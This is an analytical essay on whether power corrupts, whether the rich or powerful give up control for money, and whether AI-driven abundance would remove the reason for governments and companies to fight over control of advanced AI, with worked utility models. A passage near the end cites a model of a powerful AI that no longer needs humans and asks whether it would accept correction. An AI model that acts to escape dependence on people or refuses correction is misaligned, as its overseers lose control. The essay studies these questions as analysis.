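In *Abuse of power*, Hoeft and Mill (2024) studied people who could punish others and kept that power throughout the experiment. The 384 participants played thirty rounds in groups of four. In each round, every member got 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a common pot. Each token in the pot paid half a token to every member, so the group gained when people contributed, but each person earned more by keeping her own. One member, chosen at random, could reduce the others' earnings at no cost to herself, and nobody could punish her.

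If all four members contribute everything, each earns 40 tokens. If the punisher keeps her 20 tokens and pressures the others into contributing all of theirs, she earns 50 and they earn 30 each.

Hoeft and Mill defined abuse as penalising someone who had contributed more than the punisher. About 83% of punishers did this at least once. Some punishers could deduct up to 30 tokens a round, enough to remove the others' incentive to contribute less. The rest could deduct up to 120, enough to leave everyone else with nothing.

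The researchers measured abuse as the gap between the highest contribution a punisher penalised and her own contribution. When members couldn't see one another's contributions, this gap grew over the thirty rounds by about 2 tokens among the weaker punishers and about 5 among the stronger ones. Averaged over the whole game, however, the stronger punishers were not significantly more abusive.

In other groups, everyone could see what each member had contributed. This cut the stronger punishers' average gap from 8.5 tokens to 4.0, even though the other members still couldn't punish them. It made no clear difference to the weaker punishers' average gap.

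The 83% figure doesn't isolate the effect of power, because every group had a punisher. Some punishers may have meant well at first and raised their own contributions shortly after demanding that others raise theirs. The growth in abuse could partly be learning, as punishers found that they earned more by exempting themselves and that nobody could stop them. Hoeft and Mill attribute the faster growth among stronger punishers to power, since even 30 tokens were enough to deter people. But the threat of losing everything may instead have made the other members easier to exploit.

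### Whether power corrupts or reveals

The historian Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that power tends to corrupt. Nautilus defends the rival view that power reveals who people are, as Michelle Obama said of the presidency at the 2012 Democratic convention. On this view, power frees people from restraint, so kind people become kinder and selfish people more selfish.

Several experiments support the second view. In one, Dutch students in groups of four could take tokens from a pool of 400, and the researchers doubled whatever was left and split it evenly among the group. Competitive and individualistic students took more when they were leaders, but cooperative students did not. In another, feeling powerful made people more generous in an economic game if being fair and kind was central to how they saw themselves, and more selfish if it was not.

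The Swiss leaders don't fit this pattern so well. Leaders who scored high on an honesty questionnaire took less at the start, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty protected them once they gained power. They also found no clear evidence that people who had been selfish in an earlier game reacted more strongly to gaining power.

Gaining power increased misuse more than twice as much among leaders with high testosterone as among those with low testosterone. Schultheiss found that winning a contest raises testosterone in men with a strong power motive, which could make leaders greedier with each success. Bendahan and colleagues' result doesn't show this, because they measured testosterone before the game to compare people with one another.

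Evidence from outside the laboratory mostly concerns character. Nautilus cites a German study in which 76 prisoners convicted of high-level white-collar crimes were more narcissistic than 150 managers. In a Dutch study of 225 managers, subordinates rated the more Machiavellian ones as more abusive. These studies link narcissism and Machiavellianism to misuse of power, but they can't show what the managers were like before they had power.

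According to Sturm and Antonakis, Plato thought that power would easily corrupt people who sought it for its own sake. An experiment described in Nautilus gives his view some support. Students led a group and knew they could lose the position if they performed badly. Those with a strong wish to dominate tended to exclude talented members, which protected their position but hurt the group. Those who wanted prestige did not become more selfish in this way.

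Acton and Obama may both be partly right. People differ a lot before they get power, and many then become more self-serving if power gives them something to take. It is less clear whether the change lasts, because neither Bendahan and colleagues nor Hoeft and Mill took the power away again. Their participants may only have been responding to the opportunity they had at the time.

### Whether having power increases the wish for it

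Misusing power is different from wanting more of it, since a leader who takes 150 points may only want the points. In 1950, Russell made the stronger claim that experience of power greatly increases the love of it. To test that, researchers need to find out whether people who have held power value it more than they would have otherwise.

Because Foster and colleagues assigned the dictator role at random, their experiment on trading the role partly tests whether holding power makes people want more. Dictators asked for roughly A$4 to A$5 more to give up the role than other players would pay to get it, a large gap given that a dictator had only A$12 or A$24 to divide.

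Experience of power probably doesn't explain the gap between sellers and buyers. In each of five practice rounds, everyone had played dictator in one game and receiver in another at the same time. Sellers had therefore used power no more than would-be buyers, and differed only in having just received the dictator role for the final round. Their reluctance to sell the role doesn't necessarily mean they wanted more power, just as someone who won't sell a mug doesn't necessarily want a second one.

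Feeling powerful is an unlikely explanation too. Foster and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Eugene Chan and Najam Saqib in which feeling powerful made sellers ask less, and buyers offer more, for ordinary goods such as a keychain. The gap for the dictator role looks more like the usual reluctance to lose something. If people in office feel the same reluctance, buying power from someone who has it will cost more than outbidding her for it beforehand would have, even if her desire for power hasn't grown.

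Anderson, Hildreth and Sharps (2020) conclude in *The Possession of High Status Strengthens the Status Motive* that having high status makes people want status more, much as Russell concluded about power. Status is the respect that others freely give a person, and someone can have it without making decisions for anyone else, as a retired footballer does. Power and status may also have opposite effects on behaviour. Sturm and Antonakis cite a 2012 study by Blader and Chen that linked status to treating others more fairly and power to treating them less fairly. Having status could therefore strengthen the desire for it even if the same were not true of power. But many powerful jobs also bring status, and a chief executive who is used to being respected may cling to the job to keep that respect.

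Experiments have not found that holding power increases the desire for power itself in the short run. In the Power Game, people who paid only for power were willing to pay slightly less for it at the end of the session than at the start. In Lammers's studies, gaining influence left the desire for power about as strong as before, while gaining autonomy reduced it.

But Russell was thinking of changes over many years, and these experiments were short. The closest long-term evidence is Jenkins's 14-year study, in which the power motive rose among women whose jobs gave them influence. That fits Russell's claim, but the women had chosen their own jobs, and their scores reflected a liking for influence of any kind. Neither Jenkins's study nor any of the experiments tracked over years what it would take for people in power to give it up, so Russell's claim is plausible but unproven.

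## Do people who are already rich, or already rule, give up control for money?

In the laboratory, people give up a few pence or dollars for power. Billionaires, company founders and presidents sometimes have to choose between control and a fortune, or between control and their own safety. Their choices show who refuses to give up control when a great deal is at stake. But most of them worked for years to get a company or an office, so they probably value control more than the average person does. Their choices are therefore weak evidence about people in general, and better evidence about the kind of person who competes for a powerful position.

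### Billionaires who seek office

*Billionaire Politicians* (Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts, 2023) examined the political careers of 2,072 people on the Forbes list of billionaires. Of these, 242 (11.7%) had held or sought a formal political office, such as a seat in parliament, a governorship or an ambassadorship. All but eight of them obtained one. The count leaves out 37 people who were in politics before they became very rich. Forbes also leaves out royals and politicians whose wealth is inseparable from their power, such as Vladimir Putin.

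The rate varies widely between countries. The table combines figures from the study with others that two of its authors gave in Good Authority's *Trump is filling his cabinet with billionaires. We're not surprised* (2024).

| Billionaires in | Share who had held or sought office |
|---|---|
| China | 36.4% |
| Russia | 21.3% |
| United States | 3.7% |
| Japan and Australia | None of 65 people |
| All autocracies | About 29% |
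| All democracies | About 5% |

Billionaires enter politics at the highest rate in China, where they serve almost entirely in two national assemblies that do little more than approve what Communist Party leaders have already decided. A seat there gives a billionaire very little say over other people, but it signals the party's approval and brings contacts with the officials who control access to capital. This suggests that billionaires don't seek office mainly because they enjoy power, since the rate should then be highest where office brings the most power.

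In Russia, holding office may be a way to show loyalty. The government arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the country's richest person, in 2003 and froze his assets. When he left prison a decade later, he had a tiny fraction of his former wealth. A Russian billionaire who joins parliament as an ally of the president may simply want to avoid the same fate.

Billionaires in a democracy with reliable courts can criticise the government and still keep their money. They can also fund candidates or buy a newspaper, which spares them the campaigning and public scrutiny of running for office. Krcmaric and colleagues think this explains why so few of them run, but they inferred these motives from the pattern across countries and did not ask the billionaires.

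The low rate in democracies therefore doesn't show that billionaires there have no interest in power. According to an Oxfam report described in *The great power gap* (Rogelberg, 2026), 100 billionaire families supplied one in six dollars that candidates, parties and committees spent in the 2024 American elections. Donors may also have given some of that money to protect their wealth, since taxes, tariffs and regulation affect it.

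Some billionaires seem to want office for more than protection. Outside China, 56% of the offices billionaires held or sought were filled by direct election, which exposes a candidate to public defeat. More than 60% of the billionaire politicians pursued more than one office, and the French industrialist Serge Dassault pursued 16. Rick Caruso spent over $100 million of his own money running for mayor of Los Angeles in 2022 and lost.

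That sum is far larger than any in the experiments, but it may have been a small sacrifice. If utility is logarithmic in wealth, a candidate with $2 billion who spends $100 million loses as much satisfaction as someone with $100,000 who spends $5,000, an amount plenty of people spend on a hobby.

Almost nine in ten billionaires have never sought political office. This is good evidence that great wealth doesn't usually lead to a political career, but it doesn't show that wealth satisfied their desire for power. Many of them run large companies, where they already make decisions for thousands of people.

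### Money-making as an outlet for ambition

Keynes might have seen the billionaires who stay out of politics as support for his view that making money can replace ruling other people. In *The Passions and the Interests* (1977), the economist Albert Hirschman traced this idea to writers of the 17th and 18th centuries who doubted that preaching or reason could restrain the ambitions of princes. Some of them proposed using one passion to control another, and they chose the love of money because it seemed calmer and more predictable than the love of glory or conquest.

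Hirschman found more than one account of how this would work. Money-making might keep ambitious people harmlessly busy, as Keynes later argued. Commerce might also restrain rulers by making violence unprofitable. Montesquieu's example was the bill of exchange, a written order for payment that let merchants move their wealth across borders. A prince who tried to seize their fortunes would then get little and drive trade away.

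The billionaire data fit the first account only loosely. About 95% of billionaires in democracies have not sought office, as Keynes would expect, but some buy influence instead. To test his claim properly, researchers would need to know what these people would have done if they'd had no chance to get rich. The second account depends on wealth being safe from the ruler. Where a government can take a fortune, as Russia's took Khodorkovsky's, being rich gives people a reason to seek office. *Twilight of the oligarchs* argues that states in more of the world are set to reassert control over capital, which would make this defensive motive more common.

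Hirschman also described doubts about the theory. Adam Smith thought people pursue wealth largely to win the regard of others. If so, the love of money comes partly from ambition and can't be relied on to restrain it. Alexis de Tocqueville feared that citizens absorbed in their private fortunes would stop paying attention to politics, making it easier for an ambitious man to take over the government.

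### Founders who would be rich or king

Company founders face a more direct choice between money and control. A founder who wants her company to grow usually needs investors, experienced managers and perhaps a co-founder, and they ask for shares and a say in return. Wasserman (2008), in *The founder's dilemma*, called this a choice between being "rich" and "king".

In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, Wasserman (2017) later measured the trade-off in a survey of 6,130 American technology and life-science startups. He gave each company one point if a founder was still chief executive, and another if founders and other insiders held more than half the board seats. He then compared the company's score with its value at its latest round of financing, before counting the new money.

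Each extra point went with a fall of 0.158 to 0.199 in the natural logarithm of the company's value, depending on the analysis. To turn that into a percentage:

*e*^(−0.158) ≈ 0.854 and *e*^(−0.199) ≈ 0.820

So each added level of founder control was associated with a company value about 15% to 18% lower. (The paper gives the reduction as 17.1% to 22.0%, but those figures are how much more a company is worth with one level less of founder control.) By the smaller estimate, a company worth $10 million with no founder control would be worth about $8.5 million if the founders kept either the top job or the board, and $7.3 million if they kept both. The link was clear in companies aged three or more but absent in younger ones.

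The smaller estimate comes from companies that answered the survey more than once, which let Wasserman compare each company with itself in different years. This rules out explanations based on fixed differences between companies, such as a better original idea, but not those based on changes over time. For example, if a product suddenly starts to sell, the company becomes more valuable, and that may attract investors who demand seats on the board. The rise in value would then lead to the loss of control. Wasserman says his tests do not assume that cause and effect run in one direction.

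Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, offer better evidence that keeping a founder in charge of a startup can hurt its performance. They used changes that 14 American states made to their laws on non-compete agreements, which restrict employees from joining rival companies. These changes made it easier or harder for investors to find a new chief executive, regardless of how any particular startup was doing. In a simple comparison, startups that replaced their founders did worse, perhaps because investors tend to remove founders when a company is in trouble. After using the legal changes to correct for this, Ewens and Marx found that replacing the founder improved performance.

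But neither study shows that founders chose between money and control, and the decision often isn't theirs. Wasserman's 2008 article reports that in 212 startups, half the founders were no longer chief executive by the time the company was three years old, and that four out of five entrepreneurs are forced to step down. In a talk, STVP's *When Founders Are Replaced* (2024), he compares this to being fired as the parent of one's own baby. A founder may become rich after her board removes her, or stay in charge because no investor wanted her company, without having chosen either outcome over the other.

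The figures also show the value of the company, not the founder's own wealth. A founder with half of a $7.3 million company has $3.65 million, while one with 30% of a $10 million company has only $3 million, so the "king" can be the richer of the two. Wasserman did not measure the value of founders' stakes. He did find no relationship between founders holding most of the shares and one of them still being chief executive, so founders who keep the job may not usually have a larger stake.

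Lew Cirne, a founder in Wasserman's paper, faced the choice between money and control twice. He started the software company Wily Technology in 1997 and gave investors three of the five board seats within about two years. The board then replaced him as chief executive, and his successor sold the company for $375 million in 2006. Cirne admitted that he could never have achieved that himself, but he regretted the early decisions that had led to his replacement. At his next company, New Relic, he had no co-founder and used his own money for as long as he could. He made sure he kept control of the board and stayed chief executive, even if that meant the company would be worth less.

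Being rich did not make Cirne less interested in control, and his wealth probably helped him keep control because he could put off asking investors for money. Logarithmic utility predicts this for someone whose wish for control stays the same while his wealth grows. But he is only one case, and he may have mainly wanted to avoid being removed again. The founder of Steria, a French computer services company, turned away co-founders and outside investors to stay independent and in control of his own future. He seems to have wanted personal control more than power over others. The same ambiguity applies to the founders of AI companies, who have faced the choice between money and control with far more money involved.

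### Presidents who reach the end of their terms

A president whose final term is ending has to give up power or get around the constitution. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* covers 234 incumbents in 106 countries since 2000. About a third of those who reached the end of their term tried to stay in office, and outside the world's strongest democracies about half did. Roughly a third of the attempts failed, mostly because of popular resistance, as in Burkina Faso, where protesters burned down the legislature.

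These leaders took a considerable risk to keep their positions, but power may not have been their only reason, since the presidency can also bring money and legal protection. Blaise Compaoré, the president who provoked the protests in Burkina Faso, fled the country in 2014. A court there later sentenced him in his absence to life in prison for complicity in the murder of his predecessor. He may have loved being president, but he also had good reason to fear prosecution after leaving office.

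Some presidents try to keep power by stepping down and installing a successor they can control, as Putin did with Dmitry Medvedev. A president who does this gives up the title and the ceremony, so he is unlikely to be after status alone. Fear alone doesn't easily explain why Putin went on running the country, since for safety he needed only a successor who would leave him in peace. However, two-thirds of the presidents who tried this method failed, so giving up the title usually meant losing power too.

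*On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Elkins and Melton, 2011) found that executives in consolidated democracies observe term limits "with remarkable frequency". They have less to fear from leaving, because they can expect to keep their freedom and savings, but they also have less chance of getting away with staying. Comparing countries therefore can't show how much of the urge to stay comes from fear.

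In *Constitutional End Games*, Dixon and Landau (2020) argue that would-be authoritarian presidents comply more readily with term limits that let them return after a break. A president who feared prison would find even one term out of office dangerous, so this compliance suggests that they want office itself. But prosecutors may hesitate to charge someone who could soon be president again.

Fear of what comes after office can also have good effects. Carbone and Cassani argue that African presidents in their final term have a personal interest in impartial courts, because they may soon need protection from their opponents. If they are right, impartial courts can make it easier for leaders to leave office without giving them privileges that other citizens lack.

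### Paying leaders to leave

The Ibrahim Prize is the closest thing to a standing offer of money to rulers who give up power. The telecoms billionaire Mo Ibrahim set it up in 2006 for former African heads of state or government. Winners receive $5 million over ten years and then $200,000 a year for life. They can also apply for another $200,000 a year for their own philanthropy, according to Campbell's *Yet Again, No Mo Ibrahim Prize Awarded*. A president who leaves office at 60 and lives to 85 would get $8 million for herself. One aim is to remove the financial worries that have led some leaders to cling to power, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *No Mo Ibrahim Prize*.

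A leader must do more than step down to win the money. According to Africanews' *No ex-African leader makes mark for $5m 2016 Mo Ibrahim Prize* (2017), a winner must have come to power democratically, served only the term the constitution allows, left office in the past three years and shown exceptional leadership. An independent committee decides whether anyone qualifies. The Mo Ibrahim Foundation (2024) counts seven awards since the launch, including an honorary one to Nelson Mandela, who had left office long before the prize existed. The Mo Ibrahim Foundation (2025) announced that there was no winner for 2024, the fourth year in a row without one.

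The prize is therefore worth much less than its full amount to a president deciding whether to leave. The Mo Ibrahim Foundation's *Does a change in leadership result in improved governance?* reports that 56 African heads of state left office between 2006 and 2016, 13 of them after a coup, arrest or uprising. Only three of the other 43 won the prize. Some of those 43 were never eligible, so a president who respects the constitution has better odds than three in 43. But even a one-in-ten chance of $8 million is worth only $800,000 on average.

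No study seems to isolate the prize's effect on leaders' decisions. All the winners respected their term limits, as I-CONnect's *Beyond Term Limits* points out, but they had to do so to qualify, and they might have left anyway. Mahamadou Issoufou of Niger, who won the 2020 prize, knew that soldiers had overthrown an earlier president, Mamadou Tandja, a few months after he extended his rule in 2009.

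Africa Is a Country's *Mo Ibrahim does not have all the answers* (2021) argues that the prize has failed. African countries changed presidential term limits 47 times between April 2000 and July 2018, and the number that the research group Freedom House rates "not free" rose from 14 in 2006 to 20 in 2021. These trends don't prove the prize failed, because they might have been even worse without it. The article itself blames much of the decline on the financial crisis and on Western governments that put counterterrorism ahead of democracy.

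The article also objects that the prize is worth far less than a leader can make in power. If that is why leaders stay, they want power at least partly as a means to money, and a larger and more certain payment might persuade some of them to go. The article adds that office brings indirect gains that no sum could replace. We can't tell from the prize which explanation is right, because it has always been worth less than a leader could hope to make by staying.

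### Offers of safety

Exile offers a ruler safety, and sometimes a comfortable life, in return for giving up power. If rulers stayed only because they loved office, the safety of exile should make little difference to them.

Fear of prosecution appears to have a large effect on whether rulers give up power. In *The Justice Dilemma* (2020), Daniel Krcmaric compared rulers before and after 1998, when British police arrested the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet in London. Before then, rulers responsible for atrocities went into exile about as often as other rulers did. Afterwards, they became much less likely to go. The arrest showed that they might face trial abroad, while other rulers had little new to fear. It is unlikely to have increased the desire for power only among rulers responsible for atrocities, so the change suggests that fear kept them from leaving.

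Charles Taylor's case shows why a ruler might distrust an offer of safety in return for stepping down. Taylor resigned as president of Liberia in 2003 and accepted asylum in Nigeria. Nigeria handed him over three years later, and an international court eventually sentenced him to 50 years in prison for his part in atrocities in Sierra Leone. A ruler who has given up his army has no good way to enforce a promise of safety, so he may refuse a generous offer even if he would be glad to retire.

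Some rulers who cling to power might therefore leave if they were sure they would be safe. But most rulers who go into exile are already facing a revolt or military defeat, and have little power left to give up. Their decisions don't show what a secure ruler would accept, because someone who expects to stay in power for years has much more to lose by leaving.

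## Does the prospect of AI abundance remove the reason to fight over control?

The Ibrahim Prize offers a retiring president a few million dollars, often less than he could make by staying in office. If advanced AI multiplied the world's wealth a thousandfold, even a modest share would be worth far more than anything a ruler or founder could seize today. Rivals could receive their shares without stepping down, as long as they didn't destroy the wealth by fighting each other.

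### Drexler's argument

*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018), a talk at a London conference, starts with competition for resources. Two parties who share a fixed stock of wealth have opposed interests, and ordinary growth does little to change this. Suppose each party has half the world's wealth, and the total grows by 50%. If one takes 90% of the new total, the other loses 70% of what it had, so it has good reason to resist.

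If the total grows a thousandfold instead, a party left with only 10% is still 200 times richer than before. In Drexler's example, the billionaires remain the richest and build starships, while the world's poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. He calls futures like this Paretotopia, meaning that almost everyone is far better off than today and almost no one is worse off.

If utility is logarithmic, taking 90% of the wealth rather than half adds little to an already enormous gain. Trying to take that much provokes resistance, and a war could destroy the abundance. Drexler concludes that each party's best plan is to aim for a division that the others find reasonably fair. Even a thoroughly selfish government could reach this conclusion.

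Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, had already argued that rivals for power may each expect to gain more from compromise than from a winner-takes-all fight. Drexler adds that the prospect of growth makes compromise more attractive. His 2024 essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, gives further reasons for hope: some desires have a limit, as the lottery survey suggests for most people's wish for money, and many people can use the same information without leaving less for others.

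### The argument in numbers

Drexler makes his case with diagrams, but it is easy to put numbers on it. With natural logarithms, one unit of satisfaction is what a party gains when its wealth grows about 2.7 times. Each party starts with 0.5, and the total grows from 1 to 1,000:

Even split: ln(500 / 0.5) = 6.91

Taking 90%: ln(900 / 0.5) = 7.50

Suppose a party that tries to take 90% and fails ends up where it began, with a gain of zero. If its chance of success is *p*, the attempt is worth 7.50 × *p* on average, while sharing is worth 6.91 for certain. The attempt is therefore the better choice only if *p* is above 6.91 / 7.50, or about 92%. If total wealth grows by only half, sharing is worth 0.41 and a successful attempt is worth 0.99, so the threshold is about 41%. The more wealth grows, the better the odds a government needs for the attempt to be worthwhile.

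The advantage of the larger share is ln(1.8), or 0.59 units, in both cases. It looks small next to 6.91, but it stays the same however much wealth grows, while the amount a party risks by fighting increases.

The result therefore depends heavily on what a party gets if it fails. If it gets 10% of the new total, as the losers do in Drexler's example, grabbing control is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 73%, whether wealth grows by half or a thousandfold. The starships and orbital spacecraft suggest that the losers would live well, but they weaken the case that abundance would prevent the fight, because they make losing less of a deterrent.

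The model is also too simple for ordinary times. With growth of 3.5% a year, roughly the world's usual rate, it implies that a country should try to seize its neighbour's wealth if it has a 6% chance of success. Few governments would accept such odds, because losing a war would set them back by far more than a year's growth. The real difference between modest and enormous growth is probably smaller than the gap between 41% and 92%.

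Drexler qualifies the argument in a footnote. It assumes that the parties face the whole expansion as a single decision. If wealth instead doubles ten times and they can fight over each doubling separately, grabbing is worthwhile each time its chance of success is above 54%, even though wealth still ends up about a thousand times larger. Drexler also notes that logarithmic utility doesn't describe people well over such a range. Someone with $100,000 a year would probably care more about getting $200,000 than about whether a windfall came to $100 million or $200 million. If so, the 0.59 units overstate the appeal of the larger share, which helps Drexler's argument.

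### Adding a wish for control

The argument so far assumes that the parties want only wealth. Drexler (2024) says that abundance can partly satisfy people who care about their relative position, because they can stay ahead while everyone else prospers. But he concedes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic", and links this problem to the security of weaker parties.

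The model can include a wish for control, though Drexler doesn't extend it this way. As an illustration, suppose each party values sole control of advanced AI at 7 units, an equal share of control at 3.5, and having no say at 0. Valuing sole control at 7 units implies a strong wish for it, equivalent to the wish to become about 1,100 times richer.

Sharing both wealth and control: 6.91 + 3.5 = 10.41

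Winning: 7.50 + 7 = 14.50

Losing: 0

Fighting is now worthwhile if the chance of winning is above 10.41 / 14.50, or about 72%, compared with 92% when only wealth mattered. The table shows the same calculation for other amounts of growth.

| Growth in total wealth | Chance of winning needed if only wealth matters | Chance needed if full control is also worth 7 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 41% | 49% |
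| 10 times | 80% | 59% |
| 1,000 times | 92% | 72% |
| 1,000,000 times | 96% | 81% |

Abundance still discourages fighting in the last column, but only because a party that loses the fight also loses its share of the new wealth. If everyone instead gets an equal share of the wealth whoever wins, each party has its 6.91 units in any case, and only control is at stake. Fighting is then worth 7 × *p* and sharing is worth 3.5, so fighting is the better choice when *p* is above 50%. A guaranteed share therefore removes the deterrent, however large the wealth is.

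Guaranteeing everyone an income from AI wealth is likely to be popular, and it would be cheap. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue that everyone should share the benefits of superintelligent AI because everyone bears the risk of building it, including a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of it. They calculate that if the world economy were 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of output would pay every person $40,000 a year. If it were a thousand times that size, the same income would cost less than 0.5% of output.

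A trusted guarantee would also mean that people who want control of AI only to protect their income no longer have a reason to fight for it. Those still fighting would want control for its own sake or for some purpose other than money, and they would have less to lose than before.

### Weak wishes and costly fights

Seven units may be far too high a value for full control. In the six-country experiment, people who paid for power over strangers gave up about 8% of their money on average, which is worth less than 0.1 units. If full control were worth that little, a party whose wealth was at risk would still need about a 92% chance of winning for fighting to be worthwhile.

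If a party with this slight wish for control were guaranteed its wealth, only control would be at stake, so the figure would be 50%, the same as for someone with a strong wish for control. But even a little damage from fighting would then be enough to deter it. If a fight destroyed about 4% or more of the wealth whoever won, the party would refuse to fight even if it were certain to win. If full control were worth 7 units, the damage would have to reach 97%.

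Logarithmic utility weakens Drexler's argument here. Very rich parties gain little from a larger share, but for the same reason they lose little if a war destroys half of what they have. They lose 0.69 units of utility, however rich they are. This understates the harm of war, since wars also kill people, and a leader who might die has more to lose than part of her wealth. Drexler himself mentions global destruction as a possible consequence.

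The deterrent can also return if the contest endangers everyone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to study whether countries would agree to stop developing superintelligent AI. The answer depends mainly on how much harm losing control of the system would cause. If the harm is great enough, a moratorium can be in each country's own interest.

The model gives a similar result. A party with a 60% chance of winning would fight for control worth 7 units if its wealth were safe, but it would do better to share if there were also a 7% chance that the race would leave everyone with no new wealth and no control. When the parties expect a richer future, a smaller risk is enough to deter them. Drexler's argument is therefore strongest when the fight itself might destroy the wealth.

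### Whether half the control is worth half as much

The illustration assumes that an equal share of control is worth half as much as full control. Bostrom and colleagues think power plausibly has diminishing marginal utility, as wealth does. In their example, most people would rather be sure of having power over their own life than take a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of no power at all.

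If half the control gave a party three-quarters of the satisfaction, it would need a better than 75% chance of winning to make fighting worthwhile with guaranteed wealth, and better than 84% with wealth at risk. That would make a settlement much easier. But the example doesn't quite support this assumption about satisfaction, because the one life is the person's own. Someone who refuses the gamble may be protecting control over her own life, and her choice doesn't show how much she would value power over a second or a tenth person.

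Sharing control might instead be worth less than half as much as having all of it. Two people who each want the final say may both be miserable if each can veto the other. If half the control gave only a quarter of the satisfaction, and wealth were guaranteed either way, fighting would be the better choice for anyone with more than a 25% chance of winning. Two equally matched rivals could then both prefer to fight, even if both judged the odds correctly.

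When fighting is worthwhile only with a better than 50% chance of winning, two rivals who both want to fight can't both be right about their chances, since their true chances can't add up to more than 100%. Rivals often misjudge their chances. If each thinks it has a 75% chance, neither will fight over a thousandfold increase in wealth alone, but both will if full control is also worth 7 units. Rivals who agree that one of them has a 60% chance could instead give that party 60% of the control, if control can be divided and they trust each other to keep the deal.

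Some parties might not want control, like the people in the six-country experiment who paid to avoid deciding for others. This would prevent some contests between two parties, but it helps less as the number of parties grows. About 41% of people in the experiment paid to decide, so in a randomly chosen group of ten there is a 96% chance that at least two would. Few of them would risk much for control, but the leaders of governments and AI companies aren't chosen at random and may be willing to risk more.

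### Wants that grow with wealth

Bostrom and colleagues call a value "resource-satiable" if a limited amount of resources can nearly fulfil it. A wish for good health care may be an example. If everyone's wants were resource-satiable, a rich enough world could satisfy them all. Recent writers on life after advanced AI dispute whether people's wants would be resource-satiable.

*Convergence and Compromise*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, considers an optimistic argument about people who become millions of times richer. According to this argument, most of their desires for themselves weaken quickly as they get more of what they want, while their desire to help others weakens more slowly, so even slightly altruistic people would eventually give away almost everything. Forethought accepts that resources will go to whichever desires weaken most slowly, but doubts that these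 will be altruistic. Someone might want to own galaxies as collector's items, build ever more shrines to himself, or have more galaxy-sized art installations than his rival.

Forethought adds that billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return. Forethought admits this is weak evidence, and some billionaires may plan to give much more later.

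Wants like these weaken Drexler's argument. Suppose a party has logarithmic utility but also gains a thousandth of a unit of utility from each multiple of its starting wealth, perhaps because it wants to collect galaxies. This wish would hardly matter to it today. Assume that only wealth matters and that a failed grab leaves the party with what it started with. If wealth grows a hundredfold, the party needs an 88% chance of winning to make a grab worthwhile. That threshold falls to 85% if wealth grows a thousandfold, and to 56% if it grows a millionfold. By then the party cares almost entirely about the number of galaxies, and having 90% of them is nearly twice as good as having half. For such a party, more abundance eventually makes fighting more attractive, even without any wish for power over people.

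People may also seek resources because they want power. One view in the online discussion of *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* is that abundance would satisfy most selfish wants that don't depend on outdoing others, as long as humans keep control. But people who want as much power as possible would still have a use for more money.

Trade could help where people want different things. Forethought describes one group turning the Milky Way into a conventional utopia while another settles all the other galaxies, so that each gets nearly everything it wants. Trade helps less when people want the same thing for incompatible purposes. Two people who worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Two governments that each want the final say over the same AI system have the same difficulty.

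### Rich but dominated

A future can meet Drexler's standard of making almost everyone better off and still leave one party in charge. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could claim the resources of the solar system first. That country or company might come to dominate all the others without attacking them or making them poorer.

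A small lead could be enough to give one country power over another. In one of the paper's examples, two economies follow the same path of ever-faster growth, but one is slightly further along it. The leader goes from being about 20 times as large as the follower to about 150 times as large in one period. The follower's citizens might be richer than anyone alive today and still depend on the leader's decisions.

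The citizens' wealth would also depend on the leader's goodwill. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a bargain between humanity and an AI that no longer needs people. If the AI remains a tool, the model applies instead to the people who control it. Mohseni agrees that growth makes it cheap for the controllers to satisfy everyone else, but points out that the low cost gives them no reason to do so unless they care about other people.

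How much they need to care depends on what else they could do with the resources. Say that keeping everyone else as well off as before AI is worth 1 unit to those people, and that the controllers could use the same resources to produce 2 units of whatever they want for themselves. If they put a weight of *α* on other people's welfare and 1 − *α* on their own goal, they will leave the resources alone only if:

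*α* × 1 ≥ (1 − *α*) × 2

So *α* must be at least two-thirds. If better technology lets them produce 99 units instead of 2, *α* must be at least 0.99. The exact figures depend on how one measures each side's satisfaction, but the required weight keeps rising as technology improves if the controllers' appetite for resources has no limit.

Growth can also work in the other direction, because technology may let people live well on fewer resources. If that happens as fast as the controllers find new uses for resources, the required weight stops rising. Mohseni doubts that this could continue indefinitely, since people will always need some land, food and energy. If the controllers' goal can be fully satisfied, they may have little reason to take what others need. But Mohseni argues that this is enough only for people who care just about consumption. People who also want to be able to correct the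 AI need it, or whoever controls it, to care enough to accept correction.

### Before the abundance arrives

Drexler's argument concerns the prospect of abundance, so it can influence governments only if they believe abundance is coming. He acknowledged in 2018 that serious policy discussion didn't yet include such possibilities. He wanted researchers and diplomats to draft agreements that governments could turn to once AI forced them to take the idea seriously.

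*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of hopeful proposals, identifies the period before abundance as a major gap. It raises the question of what would prevent a "last scramble" for position while AI is advancing quickly and the institutions for cooperation are incomplete. It also notes that abundance makes conflict less attractive only if extra wealth matters less to people who are already rich and they care more about what they have than about their rank.

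The scramble could be worse if the parties expect its result to last. A government that loses an election can try again in a few years. If the first country to build superintelligent AI could keep its lead forever, its rivals would have only one chance to get a say, even if they were promised riches later.

There is also a reason to settle early. Forethought argues that people may be easier to satisfy in a bargain now than after they become rich. Today, people might give up any claim to distant galaxies for a long and comfortable life. Once they have that life, the galaxies may be the only thing left for them to bargain for.

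A guarantee of control may be more useful in such a bargain than a promise of wealth. *How to make the future better* proposes one such guarantee, protecting other countries' sovereignty after advanced AI arrives so that they feel less need to race for it themselves. In the model, if each side is sure to keep 2 of the 7 units of control, the winner of a fight can have at most 5. With equal wealth also guaranteed, a side with more than a 50% chance of winning still does better by fighting, but a certain winner gains only 1.5 units by fighting instead of sharing, down from 3.5. A fight that destroyed 78% of the wealth would cancel that gain, compared with 97% before. The guarantee therefore helps with parties that want control this badly, but it would have to protect much more than 2 units for the destruction in an ordinary war to outweigh the gain from winning.

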